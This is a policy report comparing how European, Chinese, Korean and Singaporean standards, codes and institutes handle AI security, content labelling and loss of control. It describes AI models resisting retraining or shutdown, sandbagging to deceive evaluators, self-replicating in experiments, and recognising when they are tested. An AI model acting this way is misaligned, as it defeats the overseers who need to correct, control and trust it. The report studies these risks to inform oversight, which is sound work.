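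In December 2025, ETSI's committee on securing AI issued its baseline standard, EN 304 223. The standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), sets security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* reports that it covers threats such as poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection. ETSI broke the 13 principles of an earlier version into 72 items that a company can track from design to the end of a system's life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces much of the content to a UK government code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

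ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, according to the scope statement reproduced by EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body. The British institute uses "security" much more broadly. The Estonian catalogue lists no EU law that the ETSI standard supports, so a company that follows the standard gets no presumption of conformity. JTC 21's cybersecurity draft, which is meant to provide that presumption, sets out criteria for deciding whether a protective measure deals adequately with a particular vulnerability.

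### The code for general-purpose models

The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Independent experts wrote the code, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups.

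Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents**, including cases where a model makes it much easier for someone to obtain such a weapon.
- **Loss of control**, which means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
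- **Cyber offence**, or help with large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation** of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

They must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples range from major accidents and discrimination to false content and harm to animals.

The procedure is the same for each of the four. Suppose a signatory is about to release a coding agent and has reached the list's entry on loss of control.

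1. **Scenarios.** Staff describe how control could fail. The agent might, for instance, learn that engineers plan to retrain it and copy itself to a rented server.
2. **Outside evidence.** They search the research literature and incident databases, and perhaps interview experts.
3. **Tests.** They evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They must reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. The code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.
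4. **Estimate.** They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. A label such as "moderate" is enough.
5. **Decision.** They compare the results with risk levels the company has defined in advance, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. It may also have to restrict the model or keep it off the market.
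6. **Report.** Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office its reasoning and test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
7. **Monitoring.** After release, it keeps collecting information and gives outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test the model before release. They are exempt if they search and find nobody qualified, or if the new model is about as safe as an earlier "reference" model. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no other grounds to think it unsafe.

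The fifth step is the weakest. The company defines the levels, which must be measurable, but the code does not set the point where the unacceptable level begins. The AI Office can read and challenge the company's reasoning, which is more than the British institute can do with a model it has tested.

### Who signed and who refused

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show that they do in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it will have to show that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright by other means.

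Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories, though this does not mean they refused to sign. At least six signatories are leading developers or large cloud companies, but many of the others are small firms that probably have no model covered by the safety chapter.

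Corporate Europe Observatory warned in January 2025 that the drafting favoured model providers, because they had dedicated workshops with the chairs and other groups did not. The code's list of mandatory risks still included loss of control.

### A separate code for AI-generated content

Another article of the Act, Article 50, covers content authenticity and has its own voluntary code. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the legal duties were due to apply on 2 August. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* explains that the code has one part for providers of generative AI and another for the organisations that use it. C2PA-style provenance records are one way for a provider to mark its output.

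The labelling code addresses the danger that synthetic content will deceive people or erode their trust in public information, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). That purpose is hard to find in the code's formal objective, which Munch quotes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The objective refers to the internal market, trustworthy AI and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It nearly matches the objective of the general-purpose code, so it is hard to tell from the objectives alone which code deals with fake videos and which with bioweapons.

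Unlike most of the high-risk standards, the labelling code was ready before the duties it covers took effect. The code had a narrower subject and could draw on methods that companies had been developing since 2019. Separate groups of experts worked on the code and the standards, and there is no sign in either timetable that one waited for the other.

### Must anyone test whether a model would resist correction?

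None of the European texts addresses this question explicitly. For high-risk systems, the closest subject in the Commission's request is human oversight. The standard must cover everything in Article 14 of the Act, which requires providers to design a system so that a person can intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A tester can check this by pressing the button, but the Commission does not ask for a test of whether the system would try to prevent someone from reaching the button, or behave well during the test and differently afterwards. SC 42's document on controllability has the same gap.

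The general-purpose code's definition of loss of control includes "resistance to goal modification" as one possible cause. The code also includes "harmful" resistance to goal modification in a list of tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk. Signatories must run evaluations for loss of control, so testing for resistance is the natural way to comply.

Signatories must assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" still allows a company to measure whether its model can evade oversight without checking whether it tends to. Similarly, the company must define its risk levels by capability but may choose whether to include propensities. Leaving out propensities is defensible when a model is too weak to escape control whatever its propensities, but for a highly capable model they are the more important thing to assess. The code also instructs signatories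 to interpret it according to its purpose and to use state-of-the-art methods, so the AI Office would have good grounds to object to the omission.

The labelling code does not address resistance to retraining, so a model that resisted every attempt to retrain it could still comply fully, as long as its images carried the required mark.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom others had named in posts and a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143 people who appeared to be involved:

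| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%, the figure that *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) and others reported. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones.

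The group admits most of the method's limits. The list is incomplete, since the Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200, and the researchers could not confirm every person's membership. They saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises the work online, but this is doubtful because a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to mention a standards committee on LinkedIn.

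The European Commission has given two different answers on whether industry is in the majority. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that a questionnaire within JTC 21, launched in March 2025, had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

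The two counts may be compatible, depending on how each classified consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory groups them with industry, on the grounds that nobody knows who their clients are. If they described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, they would have been counted outside industry, and without them corporations make up only 38% of the LinkedIn list. Outsiders can't check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

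CEN and CENELEC's answer, attached to the Commission's reply, gives no figures on employers. They point to the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and say these efforts go beyond what is customary. They also cite their rule that working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating in the work. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration by the Commission and judged its review of finished standards meaningful, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open.

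Headcounts are also an imperfect measure of influence. The national bodies cast the votes, and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several of them. Civil society had two of the 89 members on the British committee and 4% of the French one. An anonymous official told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people on a national committee write standards. However, an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard did not get it. The EU also pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, though none of them can vote.

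Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint is about discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. It contains no evidence that company experts kept loss of control out of the standards. The Commission officials who wrote the request for the standards never included loss of control in it.

### The European texts on the five-step scale

JTC 21's grade for loss of control depends on the stop procedure in Article 14. The grade could rise if the final risk-management standard covers systems that defeat human oversight. ETSI's grades are based on its scope statement.

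The general-purpose code is rated "assigned" for loss of control because signatories must allocate responsibility for it and provide a qualified evaluation team. They must also give that team adequate staff and computing power, but this requirement is weaker evidence than an actual budget. Misalignment is rated only "named" because the code lists it as a source of risk but lets companies decide whether to test for it separately.

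| Strand | Attacks on AI systems | Content authenticity | Misalignment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 standards for high-risk systems | Assigned | Absent | Absent | Given a definition or test |
| ETSI baseline security standard | Assigned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Code for general-purpose AI | Assigned | Named | Named | Assigned |
| Code on marking and labelling | Absent | Given a definition or test | Absent | Absent |

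## 2024 to 2026: China, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's institute took its definition of AI safety from guidelines for business, but China, South Korea and Singapore had other starting points. In China, a cybersecurity committee wrote the main official list of AI risks. South Korea set up an institute inside a state research laboratory, and Singapore chose a university centre that already worked on digital trust to be its institute. There is no single East Asian view of what AI safety covers. All three governments work on identifying AI-generated content, but they have much less in common on loss of control.

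### Loss of control in China's two frameworks

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It released its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and supplied its own English translation, which appears in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). SESEC is a project that places a European standards expert in China. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, keeps the structure of principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines but adds finer risk classes and a grading system, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

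Version 1.0 already covered loss of control. TC260 put it last among the ethical risks, as a future possibility in which an AI system could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. The countermeasures for ethical risks were limited. They included emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety, which would be useful in almost any failure.

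Version 2.0 gives human control more prominence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that it comes first in a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The principle is that developers should build in human control at critical stages so that people keep the final say. For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

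TC260 had therefore moved from describing a distant danger to proposing a device that an engineer could build. But the framework, like SC 42's document on controllability, includes no test of whether a system could get around the device.

Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" in a second sense, for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might obtain with the help of an AI system. This is misuse, and TC260's proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. Counting the phrase would therefore overstate how much the framework deals with uncontrollable machines.

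The framework is voluntary guidance, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with NIST's comparable guidance. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. By October 2025, some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 called for organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. The proposed grades depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

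Sheehan and Singer consider the framework mainly a domestic document, although TC260 also published it in English. The committee released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week, and China took a different initiative to the United Nations the following week. This domestic focus makes the framework better evidence of what officials intend than a diplomatic statement would be. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that Chinese testing of frontier models lags behind American work.

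### Political content and the other meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* can refer to protection from hackers, reliable products, human control over AI, or political stability. China's binding AI rules focus most on political stability. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main motive for these rules has been to control politically sensitive content, while privacy, discrimination and labour have been secondary concerns.

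TC260's basic requirements for generative AI, which list more than thirty risks, show how precise its rules on political content have become. The first group of risks concerns "core socialist values". It includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which governments elsewhere also restrict. In the 2024 version, assessors put at least 1,000 questions to a chatbot, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should decline. TC260 has set no comparable pass mark for loss of control.

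As Sheehan and Singer point out, a system that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. A government that censors chatbots therefore has its own reason to worry about machines that disobey. But a high pass rate on the content test is no evidence about whether a model would resist being shut down. A model could give an acceptable answer to every political question and still copy itself to another server when its operator tried to shut it down.

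### Chinese labels, pledges and a research network

Four Chinese agencies issued labelling rules in March 2025 that took effect on 1 September. The rules require one label that people can see or hear, such as a notice on a video, and another hidden in the file's metadata that identifies the service that made the content.

Suppose somebody generates a video of a flooded street and uploads it to a social media platform. The platform has to check the file and choose one of three notices:

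1. If the metadata contains the hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the video is AI-generated.
2. If the label is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the video, the platform calls it possibly AI-generated.
3. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform finds other signs of AI, it calls the video suspected AI-generated content.

Unlike C2PA, the Chinese rules also try to catch people who hide a file's origin, and they forbid the malicious removal of labels. The third check is the hardest because the platform has to recognise AI-generated material from the content itself, and it will sometimes be wrong.

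Company commitments are looser. In December 2024, seventeen firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, whose secretariat is at a research academy under the industry ministry. The firms promised to manage risks with dedicated teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety. A company that set up such a team would reach "assigned" on the five-step scale, but signing the commitments does not show that it did, and the alliance set no penalty for breaking them. The pledge to support frontier safety research could cover work on loss of control or on the use of AI in cyberattacks.

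China's counterpart to the national institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris summit in February 2025. It connects existing universities, laboratories and policy institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In Chinese it is called a research network, and "development" comes before "safety" in the name. China is not a member of the international network of institutes, so the association gave foreign governments a point of contact in China.

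Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international organisation promoted by China will replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance, while the internet regulator keeps its influence at home through the cybersecurity committee, TC260. This is one commentator's forecast, but if it is right, the Chinese body that most resembles a safety institute has less influence than TC260 on what companies must do.

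### South Korea's institute

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as part of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The government assigned it to address risks from the technical limits of AI, misuse by people, and loss of control. Japan's institute did not take up loss of control until 2026.

The AI Safety Research Institute, as it calls itself in English, has one office for policy and external cooperation, one for evaluation and one for research. None specialises in one kind of risk. The institute's stated purpose includes helping Korean AI companies compete abroad. At its opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined a safety consortium, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. The institute's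 director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that it was not a regulator, and there were early worries about a staff shortage (Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*).

Under this mandate, the institute's staff test new Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action by agents, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. The institute has also worked with the American Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in connection with a map of AI risks.

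Kim described the institute's first two years in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, an interview with the journalist 김 (2026). Staff have assessed the models in a government programme to build Korean foundation models. They have also helped check AI before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly deployed it, and worked with a Singaporean research body to study the safety of agents. Kim thinks Korean tests are necessary because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English.

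Kim is worried that agents can harm people who never used them, for example by making a wrong payment or deleting the wrong file, even when no one meant any harm. The proposed safeguards are to set an agent's permissions in advance, require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse, have a second AI monitor the first, and keep logs. These would limit the damage from both misaligned and error-prone agents, but only the logs might help show which kind an agent was.

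The institute's main difficulty is getting access to models before release. Kim told 김 that companies don't give access just because the institute wants to run an evaluation, and the director hopes to secure it through diplomacy and changes to the rules. The institute cannot stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide. Kim has asked the government for an isolated test facility, where a misbehaving agent could not reach outside systems. The institute also plans a public portal for reporting harm, and 80 volunteers began sending it examples of AI errors in November 2026.

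### Two duties in one Korean law

South Korea also has a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. In the contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 31 covers transparency duties and Article 32 covers safety duties. The safety institute has its own article. A third set of duties covers "high-impact" AI in sensitive areas. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* gives the example of assessing young pupils.

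| | Labelling (Article 31) | Safety of very large models (Article 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Companies whose AI meets three conditions at once |
| What they must do | Tell users in advance that AI is involved, and disclose that output is AI-generated | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for incidents and report to the science ministry |
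| Trigger | Use of generative or high-impact AI | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and basic rights |
| Grace period | At least one year | At least one year |

The labelling rules depend on where the output goes. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a chatbot or game can use an on-screen notice or logo, but a realistic video that a user can download needs a clearer label. The agency expects transparency to be the most immediate problem for foreign companies.

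The safety threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the figure at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer using 40% of the capacity of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the threshold in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about a month.

Training compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of whether a model would deceive its operators. Better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute. A system must meet all three conditions to fall under Article 32, not just the compute threshold.

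The threshold can produce an odd result when a company adapts somebody else's model. If the original developer used 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the limit, and a customer adds 0.4 × 10²⁵ in further training, the total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁶. Under a draft ministry notice, the customer could then take on the whole safety duty after doing about 4% of the training, while the original developer would have none. The customer would have to assess risks from training it never saw. BSA (2026), a software industry lobby whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, complained that the draft did not define the "substantial modification" that transfers the duty to the customer.

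The notice, meant to set out how companies fulfil Article 32, was still a draft when BSA commented on 24 August 2026. It would require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. A report on first measures would be due within seven days of the first report, and a final report within fifteen. BSA wanted longer deadlines and asked the ministry to wait until a review of the whole Act was finished. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in delay, but the complaint about undefined terms is reasonable.

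The definition of an incident matters more for loss of control. The draft covers cases in which an AI failure harms people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, or seriously endangers the public. BSA contrasts this with California's law, which also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. If a Korean company caught its model doing this before anyone was hurt, it would be unclear whether the company had to report it. Reports of such near misses would be among the most useful a safety institute could get.

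During the grace period the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines, except for serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. General enforcement should therefore begin no earlier than January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but it can fine a company for breaching the safety duty only after the company ignores an order to correct the breach.

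Labelling has also taken up more of the help desk's time. By September 2026, 212 of the desk's 461 online queries (46%) concerned the transparency duty, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). This may reflect the number of firms affected rather than officials' priorities, since thousands of firms may use generative AI, while very few train models near the safety threshold. A further decree and notices in July dealt largely with public procurement, research institutes and other support for industry, according to NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026).

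Outside analysts disagree about what is wrong with the Act. ITIF is an American think tank that usually favours lighter regulation. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls the labelling duty and the compute threshold blunt, and recommends judging companies by performance instead of paperwork. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and would then face two sets of requirements.

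South Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The sponsors of one bill argue that the law lacks separate safety management for high-risk models. Their bill would let the state designate and supervise these models. Another would require companies to set an AI agent's permissions in advance. One bill would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling rules. Another would make developers responsible for machine-readable labels and service providers responsible for visible ones.

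A government study group of about 50 people has been reviewing the Act since March. In September, a smaller group began turning the study group's ideas into legal text, with AI agents on the agenda, and the ministry aimed to pursue changes in the last quarter of the year (이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). The safety duty may therefore change before the ministry fines anyone for breaching it.

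### Singapore's testing tools

Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute in May 2024. The institute's research areas from the start have been testing, the safe design and deployment of models, governance, and "content assurance", which includes tracing where content came from. Loss of control has no area of its own, although researchers could study it under testing or safe design.

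The AI Verify Foundation works more with companies. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), founded it in June 2023 with firms including Google, IBM and Microsoft. Its original software checks a system against eleven principles. It uses technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, and questions about a company's procedures for others, including human oversight. A company can therefore document who is responsible for stopping a system without testing whether the system would resist being stopped.

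The original tools suited models that sort or predict, such as one that decides on loan applications. In 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models (LLMs). IMDA's later starter kit for LLM applications focuses on invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. These tests are sensible for a bank's chatbot, but they have more to do with product quality than with loss of control over AI.

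In January 2026, IMDA released a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. It advises companies to limit what agents can access, keep people accountable for them and be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Singapore had no general AI law like South Korea's, so its influence depended on companies finding the tools useful. Singapore also used its experience from the foundation in the international network's joint tests.

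### The Singapore Consensus

The most detailed Singaporean text on loss of control comes from a meeting of scientists. The government hosted conferences in April 2025 and May 2026, and each led to a paper on research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Like the first, it covers the assessment of loss of control under a separate heading.

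Casper and Mindermann count two things as loss of control: AI systems actively undermining human control, and people gradually handing it over. For systems that undermine control, they propose measuring propensities separately from capabilities. These capabilities include evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. Researchers can test parts of the danger, such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown, without waiting for a full loss of control.

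In an early example from December 2024, scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software tools of an agent and told them to replicate. The Meta model produced a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the Alibaba model did so in 90%. The researchers had asked for the copying, so the experiment measured the models' ability to do it. One of the scientists behind this line of work contributed to the 2026 paper. Casper and Mindermann cite the work but caution that such results are evidence about components and do not show that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

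Tests of how a model tends to behave have an extra problem, because some models recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. The research company Apollo Research concluded that the results of its tests on Claude 4.6 were not reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Casper and Mindermann call loss-of-control assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They recommend tests that give the model fewer clues that it is being evaluated, secure access for outside evaluators, and clear, measurable red lines.

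They treat content authenticity quite differently from loss of control. They list watermarks and metadata among the measures against child sexual abuse material and fake nude images. Here they consider the science comparatively mature and say the main barrier is getting companies to agree on standards and use them. Labels therefore need spending on adoption, while loss of control needs spending on basic research.

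The contributors to the Consensus took part as individuals, so the list of their names does not show that East Asian governments agree. It includes Kim Myung-joo from the Korean institute and a member of Japan's institute, as well as IMDA staff and people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the Chinese academy that houses the AI Industry Alliance's secretariat. Casper and Mindermann describe the text as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Unlike a government work plan, it names no agency, deadline or funding for its tasks, so Kim's contribution does not commit the Korean institute to run any tests.

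Besides providing a venue, the Singaporean government had an IMDA official on the steering committee, and IMDA staff helped with the writing and organisation. A separate report on managing agents draws on practices at leading developers. Its ten principles include "interruptibility", the ability to stop an agent while it is running. Governments could use either text as the basis for a work plan. The contributors warn that better methods are not enough, since developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed.

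### The three countries on the five-step scale

Country grades reflect laws, official standards and the work of national institutes. The Singapore Consensus has its own row because counting it as government policy would raise Singapore's grade for loss of control by one step.

"Security" covers attacks on AI systems and tests of whether AI can help attackers. China's grade for content authenticity is based on its mandatory labels, South Korea's on its labelling duty and the officials who support it, and Singapore's on its institute's research area. South Korea is graded "assigned" for loss of control because the subject is in its institute's mandate and evaluation staff test agents' autonomous behaviour. The AI Basic Act alone would not be enough for that grade. China's grade would rise one step if TC260 wrote a test for its circuit breakers.

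| | Security | Content authenticity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Assigned | Assigned | Named |
| South Korea | Assigned | Assigned | Assigned |
| Singapore | Assigned | Assigned | Named |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Given a definition or test | Named | Given a definition or test |

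## 2023 to 2026: company consortia

Governments in Asia and Europe leave much AI testing to companies, which have set up consortia to share the work. Many of these companies use "AI safety" loosely. In April 2025 Trend Micro, a Tokyo-based security company, published a Japanese guide to the industry bodies that lead on AI safety. The guide listed the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and C2PA, which writes provenance rules for images, alongside the Coalition for Secure AI. A company could join all three without discussing whether an AI system might resist being switched off.

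Who can join a consortium and what its members sell determine much of what it works on. Frontria, which the Japanese IT company Fujitsu founded on 2 December 2025, is a good example because Fujitsu has been open about the consortium's commercial purpose.

### Frontria's members and the harms they fear

Frontria began with three community groups, on disinformation countermeasures, AI trustworthiness and AI security. Fujitsu (2025) also promised working groups for particular industries and a developer community that would run competitions. The consortium had 57 members at its launch and 76 by the end of May 2026. It aims to have more than 100 by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, in March 2027, and would just reach that target if it kept gaining about three members a month, as it did over its first six months.

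The first count included eleven academics, who are named alongside the organisations in the launch announcement, reprinted in Electronics Media's *Fujitsu establishes international consortium to tackle disinformation/misinformation and new AI risks*. The companies include four large Japanese insurance groups, the banks Mizuho and Intesa Sanpaolo, two Tokyo law firms, and several advertising and media businesses. Fujitsu has its own language model, Takane, but no listed participant is a leading developer of frontier models.

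The mission statement describes the harms of AI mostly as they affect companies. In it, Fujitsu warns of four main harms, "the spread of misinformation", "exploitation of AI system vulnerabilities", "fines for legal violations" and "loss of business opportunities". The last two fall on the firm that uses AI, not on the public. The page also mentions social division and damage to people's decisions elsewhere. The list does not cover an AI system that acts on a goal nobody gave it.

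Fujitsu supports its case with an estimate that disinformation cost 12.2 trillion yen in 2019. The early reprint of its release dates the losses to 2023, but the release now has the corrected year. Hardly anybody could make a convincing fake with a text prompt in 2019, so the estimate covers losses from before generative AI was widely available and can't be used to measure how much AI has added.

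The three areas also overlap more than their names suggest. The mission statement places technology to counter disinformation under "AI trust". The launch announcement gives detecting fakes used in fraud as an example of "AI security", a term most engineers would expect to cover stolen models or prompt injection. All three areas therefore deal with false content, although AI trust also covers fairness. Monash University's *Monash joins global consortium to combat AI-driven deepfakes and misinformation* also puts deepfakes first, followed by misinformation and AI security threats.

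Fujitsu does use the word "safety" when describing its consortium, Frontria. Imai (2025), in *Fujitsu establishes international consortium to tackle disinformation/misinformation and new AI risks*, said Frontria would start with disinformation and go on to "issues surrounding AI safety and reliability". None of the groups Frontria had announced by June 2026 deals with AI agents. It could add one, since the Japanese version of the slides, 今井 (2025), in *偽・誤情報や新たなAIリスクに対応する国際コンソーシアム「Frontria」創立*, plans working groups for particular problems as well as for industries. The English version mentions only industries.

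### From a suspicious insurance claim to a product

Each member of Frontria takes on one or more roles. Suppose a car insurer suspects some customers are sending in AI-generated photographs of damage.

1. **Innovation partner.** The insurer describes the fraud and lists what a tool would have to do. Later it tries the tool on real claims and helps turn it into a business.
2. **Technology provider.** Fujitsu contributes software that detects AI-made images, and improves it as the insurer reports problems.
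3. **Data provider.** Another member supplies genuine and fake photographs for training the detector.
4. **Engineering partner.** A software firm builds the detector into the insurer's claims system and helps the staff start using it.
5. **Incubator.** A further member provides money and somewhere to run the service.

The technology provider contributes to a shared pool of intellectual property, which holds patents, source code and programming interfaces. A second pool holds data, and members build tools on top of both. Imai's slides describe the aim as creating new markets by combining property from different owners. The launch announcement promises "monetization opportunities" along with solutions to social problems.

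Fujitsu brings most of the known technology. Its slides list analysis of fake images and videos, fact-checking for social media, a version of Takane for detecting disinformation, watermarks, checks for inconsistent documents, and analysis of ethical and fairness risks. The Government of Japan's *Building Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Fujitsu expects insurers to use its detector for image fraud. It also reports that Fujitsu plans a trial of technology to block attacks on large language models, which is security in the ordinary engineering sense.

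Much of this work predates the consortium. *Japan leads global collaboration to combat AI disinformation* (Sagasaki, 2026) recounts that NEDO, a Japanese government agency, chose Fujitsu in 2024 to lead a project on analysing disinformation. The money came from a programme whose Japanese name includes "economic security", a phrase omitted from the English version of the slides. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Fujitsu had also supplied five AI trust tools to AKOS, an Italian startup that later appeared among Frontria's founding participants. A company with a state research contract and a set of tools has good reason to gather possible customers. This is not improper, and the customers may well need the tools.

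### Why a detector finds buyers

An insurer can work out how useful a detector would be by counting the claims it would flag. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims, or 100, contain fake photographs. Fujitsu reports a detection rate of 97% for deepfake video. A photograph detector with the same rate would catch 97 of the fakes. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the 9,900 honest claims, or 198, staff would have 295 claims to check, and about two thirds of them would be honest.

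The detector would still save money, even though that result sounds poor. If a fake claim costs the insurer 200,000 yen and a check costs 5,000, the detector saves 19.4 million yen and the checks cost about 1.5 million. The insurer could therefore pay up to about 17.9 million yen for the service without losing money. Every figure except the 97% is invented, but a real insurer could use its own figures from a few months of claims.

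Nobody can do the same calculation for a test of whether a model would escape human control. The probability is unknown, the loss could be enormous, and most of it would fall on people who had bought nothing. The natural customer for such a test would be a company that trains very capable models, but Frontria's members mostly use models that others trained. After a bad result, an insurer could change suppliers but couldn't retrain the model.

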